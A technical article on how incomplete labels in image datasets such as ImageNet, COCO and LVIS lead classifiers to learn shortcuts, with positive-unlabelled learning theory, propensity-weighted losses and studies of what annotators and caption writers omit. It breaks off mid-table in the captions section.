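# Incomplete annotation in training datasets and the shortcuts classifiers learn from it

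## Incomplete labels, shortcuts and attribution maps

A dataset is incompletely annotated when its labels leave out things in the images that its own categories cover. Most large collections of labelled images have this problem to some degree. It matters because an image classifier, a program that names what a picture contains, learns what its training images show only from their labels. For example, one photograph in ImageNet, the best-known benchmark collection in computer vision, is officially labelled "computer mouse". For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled it. They kept the mouse and added seven other ImageNet categories: computer keyboard, space bar, desk, mobile phone, hooded sweatshirt, T-shirt and window shade. The original label is correct, but it gives a classifier only one of the eight categories in the picture.

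(The picture belongs to ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. But Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the same procedure produced the training set, so there is little reason to expect fuller labels there.)

### How a classifier learns from a label

A classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category. During training, a program computes a loss, which is large when the scores disagree with the label, and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole dataset.

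Where each image has exactly one label, the usual recipe turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_L$ for the $L$ categories into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is then $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the recorded category. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph 0.5 for "mouse" and 0.3 for "keyboard". The loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69, and it falls only if the probability of "mouse" rises. Training pushes down the score of every other category in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes "keyboard" down hardest, even though the classifier was correct to respond to the keyboard.

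The alternative is an independent yes or no for each category. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, use the standard loss for this, binary cross-entropy, which for one image amounts to

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big[\,y_i \log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the classifier's probability that category $i$ is present, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. $y_i$ can now be 1 for both mouse and keyboard. But the formula requires a value of $y_i$ for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and an image's label specifies only that one of them is 1, leaving the other 999 unknown.

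Assume-negative training puts a 0 in every blank. Cole and colleagues call it perhaps the most common approach when all the recorded labels are positive. If the mouse photograph was missing only the seven labels added to it, 992 of the 999 zeros are right, but seven of the eight categories in the picture are marked absent. Each of the seven is a missing label, meaning a category that is present but not recorded, and the 0 turns it into a false negative label. The better the classifier is at recognizing these categories, the more these false labels penalize it. A classifier that gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.95 incurs a loss term of $-\log 0.05$, about 3.0, whereas with a correct label the term would be about 0.05.

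Training can instead leave missing labels out of the loss. This works only if the dataset also has some confirmed absences, since otherwise the classifier can bring the loss to zero by predicting that every category is present in every image. The hardest case is single-positive labels, where each image has one category marked as present and the rest are unknown. ImageNet is such a dataset when it is used for multi-label classification.

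### What each labelling design leaves blank

How much a blank is worth as evidence of absence depends on what the annotators had to do.

ImageNet's makers searched for each category name and its synonyms on image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how workers saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one category and answered whether each image contained such an object, regardless of clutter. Independent checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct across 80 categories, but the workers weren't asked what else the images contained. Volkov and colleagues observe that when a picture shows several objects, the search query typically determines which one gets the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?*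 (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a "hammer" picture that also contains a screwdriver and a power drill, all about equally prominent. ImageNet's makers stopped at one label per image because labeling more would have taken too much work. By the simplest method, checking 60,000 images for 200 categories would have taken 80 times the effort of giving 150,000 images one label each.

Scene collections can work the same way. For *Places* (2016), workers judged one proposed scene category at a time, such as "cliff", and about 7.1 million images each received one scene label from 476 categories. An image of a cliff above a beach gets only one of the two labels. The dataset's categories don't cover the objects in a scene, so missing object labels are not incomplete annotation in the sense used here, but they matter when someone wants to explain a scene label by the objects in the picture.

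By contrast, *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) used a short fixed list of categories and had workers search each image for all of them. The list had 91 categories of countable things, of which the standard benchmark uses 80, and left out sky, grass and street. Eight workers went through each image by broad group (animals, vehicles, furniture and so on), and a yes from any one of them was enough to count a category as present. Workers then marked the individual instances, at most ten per worker and category, and drew outlines around them. If an image has no keyboard label, that is evidence that it contains no keyboard, because eight people had the chance to report one and none did. It is not proof, because a worker who answers no to "animals" moves on without looking for a dog, so one hasty answer can leave several blanks. The older Pascal VOC has 20 categories over about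 11,000 images, with boxes around the objects. Its scoring rules treat very small objects as "difficult" and ignore them.

*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) covers 19,794 categories, too many for people to check in every image. Existing classifiers therefore proposed candidate labels, and people confirmed or rejected each one. The average training image with verified labels has 2.4 categories confirmed present and 2.6 confirmed absent, and all others count as unknown. This avoids treating unchecked categories as absent, but people judged only the categories a classifier proposed. For the validation and test images, those were the categories to which an earlier classifier gave a confidence above 0.5, so any category it missed remains unlabeled.

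Open Images also allows a direct test of assume-negative training. Kuznetsova and colleagues trained one series of classifiers with the verified absences and another that treated every label without a confirmed presence as a 0. As the number of positive labels grew and the gains from adding more began to level off, the classifiers trained with verified absences performed clearly better.

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, relabelled COCO's images with over 1,000 categories and made the labels incomplete by design. Each category has a positive set of images, in which annotators looked for every instance, and a negative set, in which they confirmed that there is none. For all other images, the dataset doesn't record whether the category is present. To save work, they let no positive set exceed 1% of the images, so many photographs of people deliberately have no "person" label. This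 does no harm as long as users treat a missing label as unknown, but later work can easily lose the distinction between unknown and absent. For example, *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) mentions in a footnote that some LVIS objects have no annotation and count as background, and sets aside their effect on training.

Labelling every pixel gives the densest annotation. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes about 25,000 scenes labelled by a single expert, who added new names to the vocabulary as new things turned up. Six months later, the same expert relabelled 61 of the images. The two rounds agreed on 82.4% of the pixels, and the disagreements divided about evenly among shifted outlines, objects missing from one round, and changes of name. For example, one area was labelled "snow"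 in one round and "ground" in the other. Such labels are inconsistent, meaning that they are applied by different rules across similar images, annotators or sources, and even a single expert produced them. The most widely used ADE20K benchmark keeps only the 150 categories with the most pixels, which cover 92.75% of the total area.

People who write captions or tags don't work from a checklist. They mention what seems worth mentioning, and Cole and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the relevant tags are known for each image. Reporting bias is people's systematic tendency to mention some visible things and omit others. Of these annotation designs, captions give the weakest evidence that something unmentioned is absent from the image.

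### What the scores measure

Missing labels in a test set also distort measured performance. The usual measure for multi-label classifiers is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Average precision for a category such as "keyboard" is computed from a list of the test images, sorted by the classifier's keyboard score. Precision at any point in the list is the share of images so far that contain a keyboard, and recall is the share of all keyboard images found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over the levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all categories. For object detection, the list consists of boxes, and a box is correct if it overlaps enough with one that the annotators drew.

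If three test images all contain a keyboard but the top-ranked one is missing the label, precision is 1/2 at the second image and 2/3 at the third, so the classifier's average precision is 58% instead of 100%. Open Images and LVIS avoid this by leaving unverified categories out of the score. ImageNet's competition allowed five guesses per image for a similar reason, because a picture labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a classifier cannot tell which one the label names. Top-1 accuracy, the measure researchers report most often today, allows only one guess, so "keyboard" counts as an error on the mouse photograph when scored against the original label.

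The problem is worse when the test labels have gaps in the same places as the training labels. A classifier that has learned the pattern of the gaps will then outscore one that recognises every keyboard, so a high mAP is no evidence that the labels are complete.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Keyboards, mice and monitors often appear together. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a "computer mouse" image that contains objects from at least 11 other categories. A classifier that has to answer "mouse" for such images can rely on the mouse or on the objects around it. Because an image labelled "keyboard" may also contain a mouse, the presence of either object does not separate the two categories. The classifier has to use some other cue, perhaps which object is larger or nearer the centre, or the style of picture that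 a search for "computer mouse" returns. It then learns patterns that come from how the images were collected and labelled, as well as features of the object itself.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and a feature that does not define the category. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it to make decisions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, add that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. A lake in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to sort birds by habitat.

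Their survey also sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others arise when the dataset is made, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Labelling errors belong to the second group, but it is useful to distinguish them from the choice of images. Suppose that in some dataset the label "mouse" nearly always goes with a desk. The collectors may have searched for office pictures, so that nearly every mouse in the dataset does lie on a desk. Or the dataset may contain plenty of mice on sofas and kitchen tables, but the annotators recorded a mouse only when it lay on a desk. The list of labels for "mouse" looks the same in both cases. Labelling the same photographs completely would break the correlation in the second case, but only new photographs would help in the first.

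The second dataset is also worse in one respect, because assume-negative training turns every sofa picture into a counterexample, with a mouse in plain view and a label of 0. The strength of this effect depends on the labelling propensity, which is the probability that annotators record a category when it is present, and on whether that probability changes with the surroundings.

Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why a classifier would learn the shortcut when it could learn from the mouse itself. The loss depends only on whether the classifier's answers match the labels, not on how it arrived at them. Training also tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn, and it favours a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Selective labelling can make the relevant feature noisier, because each unlabelled mouse on a sofa makes the look of a mouse a less reliable guide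 to the label "mouse", while the desk remains as reliable as before.

Test accuracy will not reveal these shortcuts if the test labels share the bias. An attribution map gives each image region a score meant to show how much that region contributed to a prediction. An auditor would use one to check whether a prediction of "mouse" depends on the mouse or on the desk. The auditor still has to judge whether relying on the desk is acceptable for the task.

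## Theory: how an omitted label turns context into evidence

Suppose annotators record nine in ten of the bicycles in street photographs but only three in ten of those in kitchens, because there they are busy listing cups and ovens. A classifier that treats every unrecorded bicycle as absent will learn to count a kitchen as evidence that no bicycle is present. This argument comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which studies how to train a classifier when some positive examples are labelled and every other example may be positive or negative.

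### The product that training converges to

For an image $x$, let $y$ be 1 if it contains a bicycle and $r$ be 1 if annotators recorded one. Let $f(x) = P(y=1 \mid x)$ be the true probability that an image with this appearance contains a bicycle, and let $e(x) = P(r=1 \mid y=1, x)$ be the labelling propensity. Averaging over the two possible truths gives

$$P(r=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,f(x) + P(r=1 \mid y=0, x)\,\big(1-f(x)\big)$$

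The last term is zero if annotators never label a bicycle that isn't there. This is nearly true of collections like ImageNet, where false labels are rare and omissions are common. Dropping that term leaves the product $e(x)f(x)$.

Assume-negative training uses $r$ as its target. Over many images with the same appearance, the average cross-entropy loss for an output $q$ is

$$-\big[\,ef \log q + (1-ef)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

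Its slope in $q$ is $(q-ef)/(q(1-q))$, which is zero only at $q = ef$. So a flexible classifier with enough data ends at $e(x)f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$, and more data with the same habits of omission only bring it closer to the wrong number. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call this the naive method and note that it underestimates $f$ by more as annotators label fewer of the positives. (Misra and colleagues' model of image captions has nearly the same form, with the relevance of a visible thing in place of the labelling propensity.)

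Of 100 kitchen images that clearly seem to show a bicycle ($f = 0.9$), about 90 contain one, and the rest might show an exercise bike or a poster. If annotators record 27 of the 90, the classifier minimizes its loss by outputting 0.27 for these images. For street images, where annotators record 90% of bicycles, the same calculation gives 0.81 when the bicycle seems clear and 0.36 when it is doubtful ($f = 0.4$).

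| Image | $f(x)$ | Learned score, $e$ = 0.9 in streets and 0.3 in kitchens | Learned score, $e$ = 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bicycle, street | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Clear bicycle, kitchen | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Doubtful bicycle, street | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

With the uneven propensities, the doubtful street image ranks above the clear kitchen image, although the kitchen image is more than twice as likely to contain a bicycle. A kitchen image ranks above a street image only if it is more than three times as likely to contain a bicycle, because the street propensity is three times the kitchen propensity. Even a kitchen image that is certain to contain a bicycle ($f = 1$) ranks below any street image with $f$ above one third.

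Clearer pictures would not remove the effect. If every bicycle were unmistakable, the classifier would not need the setting to tell whether one is present. But to predict the recorded labels as well as possible, it would still have to recognise kitchens, so that it could output 0.3 there and 0.9 in streets.

### When omission changes the order

In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2019) classify labelling mechanisms by what the propensity $e(x)$ depends on. If every positive example has the same chance of being labelled, the labelled ones are "selected completely at random" and $e(x)$ is a constant, $c$. If the chance depends on the example's features, they are "selected at random". The latter name, adopted by analogy from the statistics of missing data, is confusing because the selection is uneven.

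With $e = 0.5$ everywhere, each score shrinks by the same factor, so the images keep their order and only the cutoff is wrong. A rule of "yes above 0.5" now rejects all three images in the table, while a cutoff of 0.25 correctly accepts the two clear bicycles and rejects the doubtful one. Average precision depends only on the order, so with enough data a constant propensity does not lower it.

The order can also stay the same when the propensity is uneven. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) describe the case where annotators are less likely to label a positive the more it resembles a negative, so that $e$ rises with $f$. If $e$ equals $f$, for instance, the clear bicycles get 0.81 and the doubtful one 0.16, which widens the gap but keeps the order. Much ordinary omission probably follows this pattern, since people tend to miss small or blurred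 things.

Ranking errors come from a propensity that differs between images with the same $f$, as it does between the two clear bicycles. Medical records, a standard example in this literature, show both patterns. A patient gets a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor, and Bekker and colleagues point out that this depends on the severity of the symptoms and the patient's socio-economic status. Severe symptoms also make the disease more likely, so omission that depends on severity mostly keeps patients in the right order. But omission that depends on status can lead a classifier to rank a poor patient below a rich one who is less likely to be ill.

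### Why the recorded labels cannot settle the matter

The images and recorded labels in the training data are enough to estimate the probability that an object is present multiplied by the probability that annotators label it if it is, but not either probability alone. A learned score of 0.27 may mean a clear bicycle and careless annotators (0.9 × 0.3) or a doubtful bicycle and careful ones (0.3 × 0.9). *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, makes the same point about the likelihood, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the likelihood unchanged, and so does swapping the two factors.

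*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the extreme case. A propensity of 1 everywhere, together with a classifier that predicts which examples carry a label, explains the data perfectly. Assume-negative training assumes this propensity, so a good fit is not evidence for that assumption. Since $e$ cannot exceed 1, the data do limit $f$ for the kitchen image to values from 0.27 to 1, but it could be anywhere in that range.

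Recovering $f$ from the learned score requires an assumption. If the propensity is a constant $c$, it is enough to have one region where bicycles are so plain that $f = 1$. The learned score there equals $c$, and dividing every other score by $c$ gives $f$. The survey by Bekker and Davis lists stronger and weaker conditions. The strongest is that positives and negatives never look alike. The weakest is only that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture with the whole positive distribution as a component.

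When the propensity is uneven, Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on only some of the features, which they call propensity attributes. If the setting is the only propensity attribute, an analyst can sort the images into streets and kitchens and treat the propensity as constant within each group. The most unmistakable kitchen bicycles score 0.3, so the image that scored 0.27 has $f = 0.27/0.3 = 0.9$. This works only if each setting has some unmistakable bicycles and the analyst knows that the propensity depends on the setting. If annotators also skip folded bicycles, the division gives a wrong answer, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

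Sorting fails when there are many attributes, so Bekker and colleagues fit the classifier and the propensity together. Their program estimates which unlabelled examples are positive, refits both models to those estimates, and repeats. On eight datasets with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, the mean squared error of the estimated propensities stayed below 0.1 on all but one. The test conditions favoured the method, because the experimenters had generated the omissions from artificial attributes and supplied those attributes to the program. Methods that wrongly assumed a constant propensity sometimes did worse than treating every unlabelled example as negative. Photographs are also harder than tables of data, because a network that reads the setting from raw pixels receives the bicycle's pixels too, and can mix up the two factors again unless someone supplies the setting separately.

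Another option is to assume a mathematical form for both functions. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if $e$ and $f$ are both logistic functions of the features, their product determines the two functions, but not which one is $e$ and which is $f$. Requiring $f$ to have the larger coefficients resolves this in theory, but Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, concede that nobody can verify this condition in practice.

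*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) presents a test for whether the propensity is constant. The test assumes that the overall share of positives is known. It builds a set of likely positives from the labelled examples and the unlabelled ones that a naive classifier ranks highest, then compares the real labels with artificial ones that follow a constant propensity. But uneven omission distorts the classifier's ranking. In the bicycle example, doubtful street images would enter the set ahead of clear kitchen bicycles, and the test would lose some of the evidence it needs.

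Outside evidence is better than any of these assumptions. In the health records behind *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), a laboratory assay shows who has a disease whether or not a doctor recorded it. The share of people with a positive assay who also have a recorded diagnosis can then give the propensity directly. The equivalent for images is to relabel a random sample thoroughly and check which of its bicycles the original annotators recorded.

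The same paper gives the probability that an unrecorded case is a real one, which in the notation used here is

$$P(y=1 \mid r=0, x) = \frac{f(1-e)}{1-ef}$$

An unlabelled image that looks like the clear kitchen bicycle has a 0.63/0.73, or 86%, chance of containing a bicycle. For one that looks like the clear street bicycle, the chance is 0.09/0.19, or 47%. People with a limited budget for finding missing bicycles would therefore find more by starting with the kitchens.

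### Weighting the labelled images

Once someone has a value for $e$, training can correct for the omissions. Bekker and colleagues reason that a labelled image with propensity $e_i$ stands for $1/e_i$ positive images, of which $1/e_i - 1$ went unlabelled and now sit among the supposed negatives. Let $\delta_1(q)$ be the cost of the output $q$ when a bicycle is present and $\delta_0(q)$ the cost when it is absent (for cross-entropy, $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$). Their estimate of the loss over $n$ images is

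$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\, r_i\left(\frac{1}{e_i}\,\delta_1(q_i) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\Big)\delta_0(q_i)\right) + (1-r_i)\,\delta_0(q_i)\right]$$

Each labelled image counts both as a positive with weight $1/e_i$ and as a negative with weight $1 - 1/e_i$. For $e = 0.3$ the weights are 3.33 and −2.33. Suppose ten similar kitchen images all contain bicycles and annotators labelled three of them. The three positive weights add up to 10, the correct number of images with bicycles. The three negative weights add up to −7, which cancels the seven unlabelled images wrongly counted as negatives. For street images, where $e = 0.9$, the weights are only 1.11 and −0.11.

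The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the labellings the annotators might have produced equals the loss with complete labels. To prove it, take one image at a time. If it has no bicycle, then $r_i = 0$ for certain and it contributes $\delta_0$, as it should. If it has one, annotators record it with probability $e_i$, and the expected contribution is

$$e_i\left[\frac{1}{e_i}\,\delta_1 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\Big)\delta_0\right] + (1-e_i)\,\delta_0 = \delta_1 + (e_i-1)\,\delta_0 + (1-e_i)\,\delta_0 = \delta_1$$

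This is the cost with a correct label, and adding up the images completes the proof.

The proof holds only if $e_i$ is above zero for every image with a bicycle. If annotators never record bicycles in kitchens, no weighting can make up for the missing labels, and someone has to relabel the images.

The estimate can also be right on average and still vary a lot from sample to sample. Whether annotators happened to label a particular kitchen bicycle changes its contribution by $(\delta_1-\delta_0)/0.3$, more than three times the difference a label makes in ordinary training. Bekker and colleagues give a bound on the sampling error that does not include $e$. The bound is too tight for small propensities, because the inequality behind it uses the range of each term, which grows as $1/e$. Negative weights cause a further problem for neural networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PUe*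 that a very flexible classifier can push an estimated loss of this type below zero and badly overfit the training data.

In practice the propensity is itself an estimate, $\hat e_i$. Bekker and colleagues show that the true loss then differs from the expected estimate by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\left(1-\frac{e_i}{\hat e_i}\right)\big(\delta_1(q_i)-\delta_0(q_i)\big)$$

Only images that contain a bicycle matter here, because of the factor $y_i$. For a kitchen bicycle with a true propensity of 0.3, assume-negative training amounts to $\hat e = 1$ and undercounts kitchen bicycles by 70%. An estimate of 0.5 undercounts them by 40%, and an estimate of 0.15 counts each one twice. Overestimating the propensity can never cause an error above 100%, but underestimating it can cause an error of any size.

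The formula also shows why a constant correction isn't enough. With an estimated propensity $\hat e$, training converges to $ef/\hat e$, capped at 1. Setting $\hat e$ to 0.5 everywhere raises the clear kitchen bicycle from 0.27 to 0.54 and the doubtful street image from 0.36 to 0.72, so the doubtful image still wrongly ranks higher.

### Recent estimators

Several newer methods estimate the propensity from the data, and researchers have tried them on small image collections. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose which labels to hide.

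Rejchel and colleagues fit $e$ and $f$ together and use unlabelled neighbours of labelled examples as likely positives. They tested this on 20 datasets, four of them image collections. When 30% of the positives had labels, their method clearly beat assume-negative training on 19 or 20 of the datasets under each of four labelling schemes. At 70%, it won on 12 to 15. But in the three uneven schemes, the propensity rises with the score of a classifier trained on the true labels. Labels are then omitted more often where $f$ is lower, which preserves the order of the examples, so their measure, accuracy at a cutoff, mainly reflects a misplaced cutoff.

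*PUe* studies a case closer to the kitchen problem. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and gave 72% of the vehicle labels to one type of vehicle and 3% to another. All four types are clearly vehicles, so the propensity $e$ varies between them while $f$ hardly does. An existing method that assumes a constant propensity reached 91.9% accuracy when the labels were spread evenly over the four types and 84.5% when they were skewed. Adding normalised propensity weights raised the skewed result to 87.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. The researchers estimate the propensity with a network that learns to tell labelled from unlabelled images, but such a network estimates $ef$, which is close to $e$ only where the object is unmistakable. Treating the two as equal is reasonable when separating vehicles from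 animals, but not when the object is a half-hidden bicycle.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use extra information to separate $f$ from $e$. Each labelled example comes with a confidence, the probability that it is positive, such as the share of annotators who agreed that it was. This confidence is $f$, and dividing the learned score by it gives $e$. The clear kitchen bicycle gets the weight 0.9/0.27 = 3.33, the same as before. They prove that the optimal ranking stays the same even if the confidences are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as they are in the right order.

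The measured gains are modest. Kumagai and colleagues use the AUC, the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 0.864, compared with 0.801 for treating unlabelled examples as negative and 0.862 for a similar method that assumes a constant propensity. The confidences came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, twice as many as in the incompletely labelled training set, and few projects will have that many available. When human annotators supplied the confidences for CIFAR-10, leaving them out made almost no difference (0.599 with them, 0.600 without) because nearly all were close to 1.

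### Companion objects without a category

A shortcut can also form when the labels include everything the categories cover. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that ImageNet classifiers classify pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present. The feeder has no category, so its label is not missing in the sense used here, and the propensity for hummingbirds could be 1. The shortcut comes from $f$, which is a probability among the collected images. If nearly every feeder in the collection has a hummingbird at it, a feeder is good evidence of a hummingbird in those images, and a classifier that learns $f$ correctly will rely on it.

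Adding a "feeder" label need not remove the shortcut. Suppose the collection has 100 pictures with feeders, all with hummingbirds, and the classifier gives a separate yes or no for each category. The new label adds 100 positive feeder targets but leaves the hummingbird targets unchanged, so the best hummingbird output is also unchanged and the feeder still predicts it perfectly. Learning the extra category might encourage the network to represent the bird and the feeder separately, but it might equally give the network a sharper feeder detector for the hummingbird output to use. The hummingbird loss on these 100 pictures does not favour either outcome.

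Adding 100 pictures of feeders without hummingbirds lowers the score that a feeder alone justifies to 0.5, so the classifier has to use the bird to do better. This works without a feeder label, as long as the hummingbird target for the new pictures is reliably 0. A feeder label helps mainly with finding such pictures, so that someone can count them, give them more weight in training and measure the errors on them separately. A new category would have a more direct effect in a dataset with one label per image, like ImageNet, because a feeder-only picture can't be included until some category fits it.

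### Categories that mean the same thing

ImageNet also has categories that no one can tell apart. *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". A photograph of a portable computer belongs to both "laptop" and "notebook", so $f = 1$ for each, but it receives only one label. The learned score for "laptop" is then the propensity for "laptop", and if one of the two labels is certain to appear, the two propensities add up to 1. The computer's appearance cancels out, so the scores depend only on whatever distinguishes the pictures given one label from those given the other. If a search for "notebook" returned more product shots on white backgrounds, a white background would become evidence for "notebook". If the two searches returned the same mix, both propensities would be 0.5 and nothing in a picture would favor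 either label.

When two categories are equivalent, no fact about the picture makes one name right, so above-chance accuracy at telling them apart is a sign of a shortcut. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found several pairs for which annotators accept both labels on images from either category. None of the models they examined in 2020 did much better than chance within these pairs, and they wondered whether anyone could improve on that without overfitting to ImageNet's test set. Later models apparently did improve on it, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that more accurate models use labelling biases to pick the "correct" one of two equivalent categories. Neither relabelling by the old rules nor estimating propensities helps here, for the same reason. Merging the categories, or accepting either answer, removes the problem.

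### Predictions that experiments could refute

All of this describes the best a flexible classifier can do with unlimited data. Real networks stop short of that, so a small experiment that finds no effect counts for less than a large one. Experimenters who start from complete labels and delete some of them know $e$ exactly, and can check the following:

- Deleting half the bicycle labels at random should lower the scores but, with plenty of data, hardly change mAP on complete test labels. Deleting the same number mostly from kitchens should lower it clearly. If both do equal harm, the number of labels matters and the pattern doesn't, which would contradict the theory.
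- Moving the same clear bicycle from a street into a kitchen should cut its score to about a third when the propensities are 0.9 and 0.3. A classifier trained on complete labels should show no such drop.
- On test labels with the same gaps as the training labels, the classifier trained on incomplete labels should beat the one trained on complete labels. On complete test labels the result should reverse.
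- Completing the labels on the same photographs should remove the penalty for kitchens and leave the feeder shortcut where it was. Adding feeder-only pictures should weaken the feeder shortcut even if nobody labels the feeders.
- Any skill at telling "laptop" from "notebook" should vanish on pictures that someone gathered in a different way. If it persists, the two categories differ in some visible respect after all.

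## Studies of what annotators and caption writers leave out

Omissions upset a classifier's ranking when people record something in one picture but leave it out of another where it is just as visible. Studies of how people name and describe the contents of photographs contain much evidence about such omissions.

### Naming the objects in a photograph

Spain and Perona's *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (2008) began a line of work in which 25 people looked at each photograph and named ten objects in it. The fullest account is Spain's thesis, *Modeling and Predicting Object Attention in Natural Scenes* (2011), which covers 97 photographs that Stephen Shore took in North America in the 1970s. The 25 viewers of a picture together named 24 different objects on average, so each viewer left out more than half of them. Two viewers' lists shared 6.2 objects on average, compared with 4.3 for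 lists drawn at random from the same objects. Because viewers could name only ten objects, the study measures which ones they prioritized, and an open-ended task might produce fewer omissions.

Spain defines an object's importance as the probability that a viewer names it first. Each picture has only 25 lists of named objects, so this probability is estimated with a model that treats naming as drawing marbles of different sizes from an urn without putting them back. Other workers outlined 2,841 of the objects, and a second model predicted importance from measurements of the outlines. Large objects near the middle of the picture, with little overlapping them, scored highest. Size also affects how easy an object is to recognise, so omitting small objects does not necessarily change a ranking. Omitting objects because of their position is more of a problem, since a bicycle at the edge of a picture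 can be as clear as one in the middle.

Predictions based on the outlines had a correlation of only 0.39 with measured importance on new photographs. In one picture, "pool" and "water" cover almost the same pixels and have almost the same predicted importance, but viewers considered the water less important.

Viewers also sometimes left out the most obvious object in a picture, even a house that filled the frame. When that object was a person or a house, most viewers named it very early, but others filled their lists without it. Viewers skipped the obvious object as often in their first picture as in their twentieth, so boredom doesn't explain the omissions. Spain suggests that viewers may treat a very large object as the background and think of everything else in relation to it.

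Spain tried two other instructions, asking for words someone could use to search for similar images, or for objects that set the picture apart from similar ones. Size and position predicted importance in much the same way under all three instructions, and Spain concludes in the thesis that people were performing a stable task. But the importance of individual objects changed a lot. In a picture of a man with a glass and a cigarette, the importance of "man" fell from 0.43 to 0.11 when viewers were asked for distinctive objects. The importance of a house in another picture rose from 0.17 to 0.53 when they were asked for search words.

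In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg et al. (2012) measured the importance of image content by whether people mentioned it in their descriptions. They considered size and location, and added the category of the object or scene and how likely the object is to appear in that scene or with that attribute. This last factor is closest to what the theory requires, because it makes the chance of mention depend on the object's surroundings.

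Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, recorded whether speakers mentioned an object's colour when they referred to it, for example by saying "the yellow tomato" rather than "the tomato". The more typical the colour was for the object, the less often speakers mentioned it, with a correlation of −0.86 across 42 objects. The colour of a red tomato is therefore more likely to go unrecorded than that of a yellow one, even though both are equally visible.

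### Captions compared with object labels

In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) measured how often captions omit objects that appear in an image, and tried to correct for these omissions in training. They used COCO, where each image has five captions as well as object labels. Of the 80 object categories, 73 correspond to common words in the captions. In the category that captions omit most often, they mention the object about half as often as it appears. In many categories, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. COCO's object labels also miss some objects, so the true rates of mention may be somewhat lower.

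An ordinary classifier trained on caption words, they argue, learns to mimic the reporting bias. It predicts whether a person would mention a bicycle, which is the product of presence and labelling propensity again. Their remedy is to give the network two branches for each word. The presence classifier outputs $v(x)$, the probability that the thing is in the image. The relevance classifier outputs two probabilities of mention, $e_1(x)$ if the thing is present and $e_0(x)$ if it is absent. The predicted probability that a caption contains the word is then

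$$h(x) = e_1(x)\,v(x) + e_0(x)\,\big(1-v(x)\big)$$

Training compares only $h$ with the captions. If nobody mentions a clearly visible bicycle in a kitchen, the network can lower the relevance probability $e_1$ and leave the presence probability $v$ high, or lower $v$ and leave $e_1$ high. The captions constrain only the combination, so the network's design has to separate the two. In the main version, the presence classifier scores a grid of 144 image regions and combines the scores so that one convincing region is enough, while the relevance classifier uses an average over the whole image. The network also treats mention and presence as the same thing for the first two of four passes through the data, and only then starts to learn the relevance probabilities. These choices are sensible, but they don't guarantee that $v$ matches the true probability.

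The results, in mAP, were as follows:

| Test labels | Ordinary classifier | Presence output $v$ | Mention output $h$ | Classifier trained on object labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
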